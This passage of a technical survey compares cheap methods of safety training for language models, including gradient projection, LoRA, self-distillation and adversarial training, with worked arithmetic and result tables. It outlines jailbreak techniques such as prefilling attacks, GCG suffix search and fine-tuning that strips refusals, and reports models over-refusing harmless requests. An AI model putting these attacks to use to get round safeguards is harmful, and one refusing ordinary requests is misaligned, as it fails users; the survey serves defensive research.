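In a model with two parameters, the protected direction might be (1, 0) and the safety gradient (3, 4). Projection removes the part of the gradient along the protected direction, (3, 0), and leaves (0, 4). Training can still improve safety through the second parameter, but more slowly. For a small step, the improvement is proportional to 4² = 16, compared with 3² + 4² = 25 without projection.

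Projection prevents damage only to a first approximation. Suppose the loss on general tasks is −x + y², and the model starts at x = 0 and y = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary update moves the parameters to (−0.3, −0.4) and raises this loss by 0.46. The projected update moves them to (0, −0.4) and still raises the loss by 0.16, because the y² term contributes nothing to the gradient at the starting point.

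The method also discards updates that would help. If the general loss were x + y², the protected direction would be the same, but the ordinary update would lower the general loss by 0.14. With projection, the loss would instead rise by 0.16.

As the parameters change, the protected directions become outdated, so Sun and colleagues recalculated them every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. When they skipped this in supervised fine-tuning, the score for following instructions dropped from 63 percent to 58, which was close to the score without projection.

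Computing the extra gradients increased the number of tokens processed by 11 percent, but training took 61 percent longer. Storing and applying the directions probably accounts for much of the difference. Each direction has one number for every parameter, so two directions for a 7-billion-parameter model take 28 GB at 2 bytes per number.

After supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, OGPSA raised Qwen's "average gain" from 34.0 to 42.7 percent. This measure averages the relative change on each benchmark, so a benchmark with a low starting score has a large effect. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points, although the share of correct answers rose only from 0.5 to 3.0 percent.

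With OGPSA, Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 52 to 64 percent, almost its original level. Llama 3.1 8B recovered less of its loss, scoring 67 percent originally, 43 percent after the same safety training and 58 percent with OGPSA.

### Preserving the outputs of each layer

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of individual layers. Their method, NSPO, starts by running general text through the original model and recording the inputs to each weight matrix W. If K is the matrix of recorded inputs, the layer's outputs are WK. A change Δ that satisfies ΔK = 0 leaves them as they were:

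(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

Such changes lie in the null space of K. In the two-parameter example, W could be a single row of two weights, and K could contain only the input (1, 0). Only the first weight would affect the output for that input, so the gradient (3, 4) again becomes (0, 4).

K would be very large because it has a column for every token, so NSPO uses KKᵀ, a square matrix whose size depends only on the number of inputs to the layer. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of inputs, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly each direction is present in the recorded text. NSPO puts the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005 in a matrix U and replaces each gradient G with GUUᵀ.

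For a single layer, ΔK = 0 keeps the outputs for the recorded inputs exactly the same, even after many steps, but it guarantees nothing for other inputs. In practice, the threshold allows small changes even for the recorded inputs. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's update separately. If the projection comes before this rescaling, the update can move back towards a protected direction.

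Projection takes little arithmetic compared with RL. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, multiplying the gradient by UUᵀ takes about 8,200 operations per parameter. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, so one projection takes as much arithmetic as training on about 1,400 tokens. Projection happens once per update, and a batch of answers usually contains many more than 1,400 tokens.

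Niu and colleagues built NSPO on GRPO, which scores groups of answers without a value model, and dropped the KL penalty. They measured the time for each training step and the peak GPU memory:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 81 s, 68.7 GB | 94 s, 69.0 GB |
| GRPO | 108 s, 70.5 GB | 129 s, 68.7 GB |
| NSPO | 85 s, 72.1 GB | 102 s, 72.1 GB |

The projection adds 5 to 8 percent to training time and uses about 3 GB of additional memory. NSPO is still about 20 percent faster than standard GRPO because it doesn't run a reference model.

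The team used 11,000 prompts for safety training and rewarded answers that a classifier, Llama Guard, rated safe. The next table compares NSPO with DPO on safety labels. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AlpacaEval compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a weaker model.

| Model | HarmBench, harmful answers | SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
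|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with DPO | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3-8B with NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with DPO | 18.3% | 40.9% | 80.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

DPO lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 13 points, while NSPO did not lower it. Qwen lost very little with either method, so its results are weaker evidence than Llama's on whether projection helps. NSPO did lower Llama's AlpacaEval score by 3 points.

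### Training on the model's own answers

Safety fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities when the safety data is written differently from how the model usually writes. In supervised fine-tuning, the push to make a token more likely is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a refusal contains a word with p = 0.05 where the model would have used a synonym with p = 0.95, the push is 19 times as strong as it would be for the synonym, although the refusal is equally safe with either word. Over thousands of examples, these changes in style can affect how the model writes about everything else.

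This may explain why SafeChain did so little damage to the DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues point out that another DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the dataset, and suggest that familiar text causes less degradation.

On-policy self-distillation avoids most of the mismatch. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, apply it to safety as follows:

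1. The model, as the student, writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy, the teacher, reads the same answer along with extra instructions about safety, and gives its probabilities for every next token.
3. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each token.

Where the safety instructions make no difference, the student and teacher start with the same probabilities, so there is nothing to learn. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that determine whether the model complies, which are mostly near the start of the answer. The student also learns from the situations its own answers lead to.

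The method combined safety with reasoning better than did distillation from another model or from a fixed set of the model's own answers. The comparison with fixed answers is the most informative because the same kind of teacher supervised both versions. The largest gains were 8.85 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5.49 points for one with 0.6 billion. Larger models gained less, so the benefit may be small at the scale of commercial models.

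By the earlier rules of thumb, each answer token takes 2P operations for generation, 2P for the teacher and 6P for the update. The total of 10P is two-thirds more than for supervised fine-tuning on existing text, not counting the teacher's extra instructions. The difference in GPU-hours is probably larger, as it is for online DPO.

*EOPSA* (2026) finds two weaknesses in this approach. About 8 percent of the tokens account for 80 percent of the loss, and the other tokens include irrelevant changes in style that can still harm general abilities. The teacher also becomes less reliable once the student's answer has started to comply with a harmful request. The paper proposes training only on the tokens that matter for safety.

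### SafeSteer

*SafeSteer* limits training in a different way, by choosing 50 entries from the model's vocabulary and ignoring the rest. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, describe three steps:

1. **Build a teacher.** Compare the model's internal activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction to the activations of a frozen copy makes it refuse everything, including harmless requests.
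2. **Choose the safety tokens.** Have the teacher write refusals to the harmless prompts. At each position, the 200 tokens whose probability rises most compared with the original model get a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form the set S.
3. **Train the student.** The student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training compares its probabilities for the tokens in S with the teacher's.

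The loss at each position is:

loss = sum over v in S of p_student(v) × log[p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

S leaves out most of the vocabulary, so this sum is only part of a KL divergence and isn't lowest when the student matches the teacher. Each term is lowest when the student's probability is 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the teacher's. If the teacher gives "sorry" a probability of 0.8, the student's target is about 0.29. The student therefore learns a weaker tendency to refuse than the teacher's, which is excessive.

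This may explain one of the team's results. Rescaling the 50 tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 restores the usual minimum. On Qwen2.5-7B, this rescaling reduced harmful answers from 1.5 to 0.2 percent but lowered general ability by 3 points.

One pass over the 100 prompts produces 800 answers. At 200 tokens per answer and 10 operations per parameter per token, the pass takes about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on the 4 million tokens in Sun and colleagues' experiment takes about 15 times as much compute.

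Li and colleagues tested *SafeSteer* on four models and reran NSPO. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on seven safety benchmarks and the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, *SafeSteer* | Harmful answers, NSPO rerun | General ability, original | General ability, *SafeSteer* |
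|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 1.18% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 4.68% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 5.35% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 3.75% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

*SafeSteer* cut harmful answers by about two-thirds in the Qwen models but had little effect on Llama-3-8B. All four models had already been through safety training, so few harmful answers were left to remove. The results don't show how well refusals learned from 100 prompts persist after later fine-tuning.

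When training covered the whole vocabulary, average scores in mathematics and coding were 0.4 to 0.9 points lower for the Qwen models and 2.3 to 3.9 points lower for the Llama models. A poor choice of tokens can also make a model much less safe. When the original Llama-3-8B wrote the answers used to choose the tokens, most of the chosen tokens were line breaks, and training on them raised the share of harmful answers on the JailbreakBench test from 1 to 75 percent.

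NSPO reduced harmful answers in only one of the four models, which conflicts with the large improvements that Niu and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The use of different judges explains part of the difference, since the original models also had far fewer harmful answers in the later tests. But the later judge was mostly Llama Guard, which should have favoured NSPO because the same classifier rewards answers during NSPO training. The rerun may have used unsuitable settings. A method that barely changes a model will also preserve its abilities, so showing that abilities were preserved is of little value without also showing that the model became safer.

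### Over-refusal and untested abilities

A model can score well on all these safety tests by refusing too much. Sun and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, but reported only the results for its unsafe requests. Niu and colleagues include instructions for judging OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal, but report no scores. Over-refusal is a real risk for NSPO because a policy that refuses every request would earn the full safety reward.

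The general benchmarks give some indirect evidence about over-refusal. A model that often refused ordinary requests would do badly on AlpacaEval, but *SafeSteer* lowered the four models' scores by only 0.9 to 2 points. The small drop rules out frequent refusals of everyday requests, but not of borderline ones, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine. Over-refusal could also account for some of the apparent loss of knowledge, because a model that refuses a SimpleQA question gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly.

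NSPO's sample of protected examples covered common sense, mathematics and code, and its mathematics examples appear to come from GSM8K, which is also one of the benchmarks. Good results in these areas don't show that the method preserves translation, long conversations or tool use. Adding examples of those tasks would protect more abilities but leave fewer directions in which safety training can change the model.

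A sample sometimes protects abilities that its examples don't cover. NSPO preserved mathematical ability equally well when its sample contained only code. In OGPSA, 200 mathematics problems restored Qwen's SimpleQA score almost as well as examples of truthful answers did, while examples of helpful answers restored it much less. It is hard to predict which abilities a sample will protect, so developers have to test the important ones after training.

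Model size and type also limit the evidence. The projection and *SafeSteer* experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. None of these models had the long reasoning training of the 32-billion-parameter models that lost up to half their reasoning score. Erichson and Dong did test reasoning models, but found the largest benefits in the smallest ones.

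## Small safety datasets and low-rank updates

Teaching a model to refuse takes little training. *SafeSteer* used 100 harmful prompts, and several other methods need a few thousand. It is less clear how long the refusals last, because developers and users often fine-tune a model again after its safety training.

### Preference training for a few dollars

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave four finished models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families an extra round of DPO. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests and rewrote them in about 20 jailbreak styles, such as a question in the past tense, which produced 61,830 prompts. They ran each model on the prompts set aside for training and kept those that drew an unsafe answer. Each preference pair ranked a safe answer from another model above the model's own unsafe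 answer. The final datasets had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, depending on the model.

The attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percent (apparently percentage points) on subjects and attack styles absent from training. In three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs. The number of pairs mattered more than the variety of subjects and attacks.

Training took between 8 minutes and 1.6 hours on one H100 GPU for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and between 1.3 and 10.2 hours for those with 70 or 72 billion. The team estimates that the longest runs cost about $3 and $20, respectively. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so a 1.6-hour run uses under 6 × 10^18 FLOP. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6PT rule, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

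These prices cover only the final training runs. The whole project used far more, and most of it went into testing:

| Activity | Runs | Total running time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 270 | 45 hours | 735 kWh |
| Safety tests | 1,048 | 1,029 hours | 1,524 kWh |
| Tests of general ability | 58 | 141 hours | 171 kWh |

The safety tests used about twice as much energy as training. They ran 23 times as long, but running time exaggerates the difference because it does not account for the number of GPUs, and the larger models trained on 64 at once.

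Training on more data also made some models refuse too many harmless requests. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model became the safest of the four, but after training on nearly 4,000 pairs it refused over 20 percent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 50,000 examples, refused up to 35 percent of the main set and 70 percent of a harder set. The largest Qwen model showed no such increase, so the right amount of data depends on the model.

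### AlphaAlign

DPO needs examples of good and bad answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, used RL instead, with only a label for each prompt that marks it as harmful or harmless. The model first writes some reasoning about whether the request is safe and then gives its answer. It can earn two rewards:

- **Safety reward.** Every response earns a small reward for following the required format. A program then searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to detect a refusal. Refusing a harmful request earns a further reward, and refusing a harmless one brings a penalty of the same size.
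- **Helpfulness reward.** For a harmless request, a reward model scores a group of answers. Each answer that isn't a refusal earns max(0, (score − mean) / standard deviation).

If three answers to a harmless request score 1, 2 and 3, their helpfulness rewards are 0, 0 and 1.22. The cut-off at zero ensures that a mediocre answer never gets a lower reward than a refusal.

Training used about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful, and took fewer than 200 steps. The table shows the results for three models. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewording a harmful request until the target complies. WildGuardTest includes ready-made jailbreaks, and CoCoNot contains harmless requests that resemble ones a model should refuse.

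| Model | PAIR, attack success | WildGuardTest, attack success | CoCoNot, correct answers | GSM8K, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7% → 4.6% | 31.6% → 6.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8% → 0.6% | 14.0% → 2.4% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% → 0.2% | 27.1% → 0.3% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 |

Zhang and colleagues claim that AlphaAlign breaks the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The Qwen results mostly support this, but the Llama model lost 8.3 points in mathematics. The safety scores may also be slightly too favourable, because the tests first checked answers with the same phrase search that determined the reward in training. This search could miss a harmful answer that contains an apology.

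Training for 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, produces 25,600 answers. At 200 tokens per answer and PPO's 20 operations per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, over 60 times as much as one pass of *SafeSteer*.

### How low-rank adapters work

Training also becomes cheaper when fewer weights change. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

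new W = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 trained weights, about 0.4 percent of the number in W. Developers usually multiply BA by a constant that controls the strength of the update.

For an input x, the adapter adds B(Ax) to the layer's output. The matrix A measures 8 features of the input, and B adds a fixed direction to the output for each one. At rank 1, the adapter measures one feature and adds one direction in proportion to it. This may be enough for refusal, since earlier studies found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses.

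LoRA trains 0.4 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning but reduces compute by only about a third, from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4. It skips the gradient calculation for the frozen weights W, but each token must still pass forward through W and the error must still pass back through it. The memory saving is larger. At 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 for each frozen one, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 15 GB instead of 112 GB, not counting activations.

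### Whether a small update preserves reasoning

Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset severely damaged reasoning when Huang and colleagues updated every parameter. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated this kind of training with rank-1 adapters. They trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, science and coding.

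The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at coding and the 8-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at competition mathematics, while the smallest model improved a little. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit. In the largest model, which has 48 layers, putting adapters in only 16 middle layers worked about as well as putting them in every layer for mathematics and science, and slightly less well for coding.

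Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the damage from full fine-tuning to unnecessary changes. In most layers, the update had a stable rank of 40 to 100, which roughly means that it changed the weights in that many directions. In a simplified linear model they analysed, the loss of the original ability is at most proportional to the adapter's surplus rank divided by that ability's intrinsic dimension, which measures how many directions the ability depends on. If refusal needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 8, the surplus is 7. The damage is then at most 7 percent of the maximum for an ability with dimension 100, but up to 70 percent for one with dimension 10.

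The proof assumes that refusal and the original ability depend on perpendicular directions, which already removes much of the conflict between them. The theory predicts that LoRA works less well when the ability to be preserved is simpler. In line with this, LoRA gave a poor trade-off for a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on instruction following. But that model was much smaller than the others, so its size could be the reason.

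The experiment may not have saved any compute. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the LoRA adapters for 10 passes through the data and the full models for 5. LoRA takes 4 operations per parameter per token and full fine-tuning takes 6, so the complete LoRA run takes a third more arithmetic, although an earlier checkpoint might have been good enough. They also left out jailbreaks, so the results show only that a rank-1 update can teach a model to refuse plainly worded requests.

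### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

A model may learn to refuse quickly because it changes very little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their untrained base models. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. At every position k in an answer, they gave both models the request x and the tokens y before that position, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

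difference at k = KL(aligned(· | x, y_<k), base(· | x, y_<k))

The safety-trained model differed greatly from the base model over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

A second experiment showed that whether a model gives a harmful answer depends heavily on the answer's opening words. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2 percent without any training. When they started the safety-trained models' answers with more and more tokens of a harmful answer, attack success rose from near zero to over 50 percent. Anyone who controls how the model generates text can use this method, called a prefilling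 attack.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the examples a model is trained on. Human-written refusals don't begin with part of a harmful answer. In RL, a model that has learned to open with an apology rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

A model can be trained to recover from a harmful start using examples in which the answer begins with harmful text and then turns into a refusal. This training changed the model's predictions deeper into the answer and often made it more resistant to common attacks. It uses the same algorithm as ordinary fine-tuning, so only the extra tokens require additional compute.

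Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute incomplete safety learning to weaker gradients at later token positions. They identify tokens that the base model still considers more likely than the safety-trained model does. Lowering the probability of these tokens during generation cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5 to 0.2 percent. The base model has to run alongside the safety-trained model, which doubles the compute for every answer.

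To avoid this, Bach and colleagues trained the correction into the model and reported 48 to 98 percent fewer successful attacks. Running both older models during training adds about 4 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, which increases training compute by about two-thirds. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the method also trains on harmful openings.

Another approach keeps the decision to refuse or comply early in the response but makes it depend on more than an apology. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request and record a decision before it answers. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. AlphaAlign's safety reasoning has a similar role. An attacker who can prefill text could presumably write a false assessment too, so this design may protect a hosted model better than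 one whose weights are public.

### Losing refusals in later fine-tuning

Because the refusal depends on a few tokens, a little more training can remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22 percent after two updates, 76 percent after four and 88 percent after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

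Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, although usually less than harmful data does. In a dataset of mathematics problems or customer questions, every request gets an answer, so a model trained on it becomes more likely to begin any reply by complying, even when the request is harmful.

One defence is to limit how far fine-tuning can move the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. Qi and colleagues built this limit into the loss and found that it made safety more persistent. The developer needs the original model's probabilities for the training answers. Running a frozen copy to get them takes 2 operations per parameter per token, which adds a third to the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. If the dataset is fixed, the developer can instead calculate the probabilities once and store them.

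Safe LoRA, published by Hsu and colleagues in 2024, restricts weight changes by projecting each adapter's update onto directions that separate a safety-trained model from one without safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that methods of this kind often fail when the model is being taught reasoning, because reasoning requires larger changes to the weights. A strict limit on these changes protects refusals but can stop the model from learning the new task.

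Such limits only help when the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep the model safe, or when a company runs the fine-tuning for its customers. An attacker with the weights can leave the limit out. A well-meaning developer can also repeat the safety training after fine-tuning. This costs a few dollars per run and may be simpler than restricting every update, but the developer also has to repeat the safety tests.

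### Loss functions and token budgets

The loss function also affects how much safety a model loses. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six loss functions or training formats, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. They then tried five simple jailbreak prompts. With up to 50,000 tokens, the choice made little difference to safety. From 200,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the models increasingly easy to attack, while two alternatives did better:

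- ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that favours safe answers over unsafe ones. Since it processes two answers for every prompt, it takes about twice the compute per example.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behaviour, such as faulty logic, to half of the training prompts. The idea is that the model will then connect such behaviour with being asked for it. Apart from a few extra tokens, it adds no compute.

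After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 8.7 percent with ORPO and 9.3 percent with inoculation prompting. Its accuracy in mathematics was 60 percent with ORPO and 73.5 percent with inoculation prompting. For most purposes, a 0.6-point reduction in attack success rate would not justify losing 13.5 points of accuracy.

The averages across all token budgets give weaker support for the claim that the loss function matters. On mathematics, the average attack success rate was 8.5 percent for supervised fine-tuning and 10.1 percent for inoculation prompting. A KL penalty, which the paper recommends for limiting the damage, had the highest rate at 11.5 percent. In the other three subjects, all six methods scored between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, and the differences were within the margin of error. The evidence for choosing a particular loss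 therefore comes mainly from the larger budgets.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also used unsafe answers as rejected examples in DPO and ORPO, but not in supervised fine-tuning, so ORPO's advantage may come partly from this extra safety data. Every experiment used adapters and fewer than a million tokens, so the results can't show how much safety a model loses in a long fine-tuning run.

### Safety training that lasts in agents

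Safety training proved more durable in a different setting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Most of the tasks came from legitimate requests that an agent could handle carelessly. For example, when a user asks to increase a patient's dose of medicine without saying by how much, a safe agent asks for the amount before changing the record.

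Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO and low-rank adapters, first for safety and then for helpfulness. He measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Suppose a model scores 1.0 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.0 after safety training alone, and 1.84 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Its persistence is 0.84 / 1.0, or 84 percent, which matches the average Plaut found. When helpfulness training came first, the later safety training removed almost all of the helpfulness gain.

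This doesn't contradict the results on refusals, because those concern a different kind of safety. An agent that checks before it acts can still complete the task, so helpfulness training is less likely to undo the habit. The second stage also contained no harmful examples like those Qi and colleagues used.

Safer models were still less helpful, with differences in safety accounting for 77 percent of the variation in helpfulness across all the training configurations. Training for both at once followed the same trend, even though the data included agents such as GPT-5.1 that scored well on both. This may be partly because the combined dataset was much smaller than the others.

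Plaut also has not ruled out that the safety gains survived only because the helpfulness training was ineffective. The study covers one benchmark and one training algorithm. Testing more would have taken a lot of compute, since each configuration took about 20 GPU-hours and the full set about 400 GPU-days.

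## Adversarial training at lower cost

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in their usual wording or in a fixed set of jailbreaks. An attacker can search for a wording that this training didn't cover. In adversarial training, the developer runs such a search during training and teaches the model to refuse the requests the search finds. The search can take far more compute than the weight updates, so recent methods try to reduce the compute it needs.

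### The min-max objective

Adversarial training places one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: E[maximise over δ in T(x): L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is an input, y is the desired output and L is the loss. The inner step searches an allowed set T(x) for the change δ that maximizes the loss. The outer step updates the weights to lower that loss. Because the weights keep changing, old attacks stop working and the search has to continue throughout training.

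In language models, the attacker usually wants a particular harmful answer ŷ, so the inner step looks for the change that makes ŷ most likely.

This search is easy for images, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts and the gradient shows which changes help. Text can't be changed this gradually, because each token is either kept or replaced with a different one. An attacker who can add a 20-token suffix to a request, from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has about 10^90 suffixes to choose from.

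Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then runs the model on each candidate to see which works best. A complete attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues built GCG into a training method called R2D2. To save compute, R2D2 reuses suffixes from earlier in training and improves them with five more GCG steps each time. With 512 candidates per step, this still takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for every adversarial example.

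### Attacking embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the search from tokens to embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before its first layer. Embeddings can change by any amount, so gradients can guide the attack directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), repeats this update ten times for each harmful request:

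δ ← δ + α × sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

The step size is α, and a limit ε keeps the change to each token's embedding small. The model then trains on three losses:

- The toward loss makes the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that" more likely under attack.
- The away loss makes the harmful answer less likely under attack.
- The utility loss trains the model on ordinary conversations without any attack.

CAT uses about seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. It also reduces the toward and away losses to almost nothing once they pass a cut-off. In early trials, the away loss tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests.

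The preference version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It builds on IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss:

loss = (log[f(y|x + δ) / f₀(y|x)] − log[f(ŷ|x + δ) / f₀(ŷ|x)] − 1/(2β))²

Here f₀ is the original model, which always sees the request without the attack. With β = 0.25, the target is 2, so training aims to raise the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The fixed target also discourages the model from starting to refuse everything.

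### Where the saving comes from

An embedding attack takes 20 passes, 10 forward and 10 backward. R2D2's attack takes 2,570, or 128.5 times as many. Counting both kinds of pass equally is reasonable, because a backward pass that skips the weight gradients takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

Over a whole run, the gap is larger:

| Method | Adversarial examples | Total passes | R2D2's total relative to this |
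|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 64,000 | 165,632,000 | 1 |
| CAPO | 23,040 | 552,960 | 299 times |
| CAT | 6,240 | 234,000 | 708 times |

Xhonneux and colleagues' headline figure is the 299-fold saving in compute for CAPO relative to R2D2. The saving comes both from attacks that take less compute and from a shorter run, since CAPO trained on about a third as many adversarial examples.

R2D2 uses much more compute than other fine-tuning but much less than pretraining. If each pass covers 256 tokens, an R2D2 run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1.4 percent of the compute needed to pretrain such a model on 1 trillion tokens, while CAT takes about 0.002 percent. A large company could afford either. CAT's savings matter more to small research groups and to developers who want to repeat the training for every new version of a model.

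The attack can use even less compute. Xhonneux and colleagues tried CAPO on Gemma-2B with one attack step instead of ten, which reduced the passes in the whole run to a quarter. GCG's success rate was 7.5 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after ten-step training and 70 percent for the original model. The one-step version lost slightly more general ability. Training with the same loss but no attack barely changed the success rate, so the attacks are necessary, though they can be very weak.

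### Robustness and refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They attacked the models with GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves human-written jailbreak templates) and PAIR (which rewords the request). They also tested the models on 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story".

| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
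|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

Some of the Zephyr figures are uncertain. The paper gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 60 percent in a table and 40 percent in the text. It also reports a figure of 99 percent, which is not possible with 40 requests.

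R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests based on their writing style. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" The problem did not show up on standard benchmarks because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, and R2D2 mostly refused when the template was present.

On a larger set of questions, the difference between R2D2 and CAT was smaller. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 questions from the knowledge test MMLU with the chat template on, R2D2 refused 308, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. CAT also lowered Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.3 to 5.5 out of 10, slightly below R2D2's 5.7.

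Phi-3-mini with CAPO could still have a real weakness despite its perfect score, because testing on 40 prompts leaves a wide margin of error. A model that gave harmful answers to 7 percent of attacks would have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 40.

### Why embedding changes might carry over to text

Attackers who use a model through a chat window can change only the text, so it isn't obvious that training on altered embeddings would stop them. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies a simplified case in which a linear transformer receives several worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples, while the attacker perturbs the original inputs at test time.

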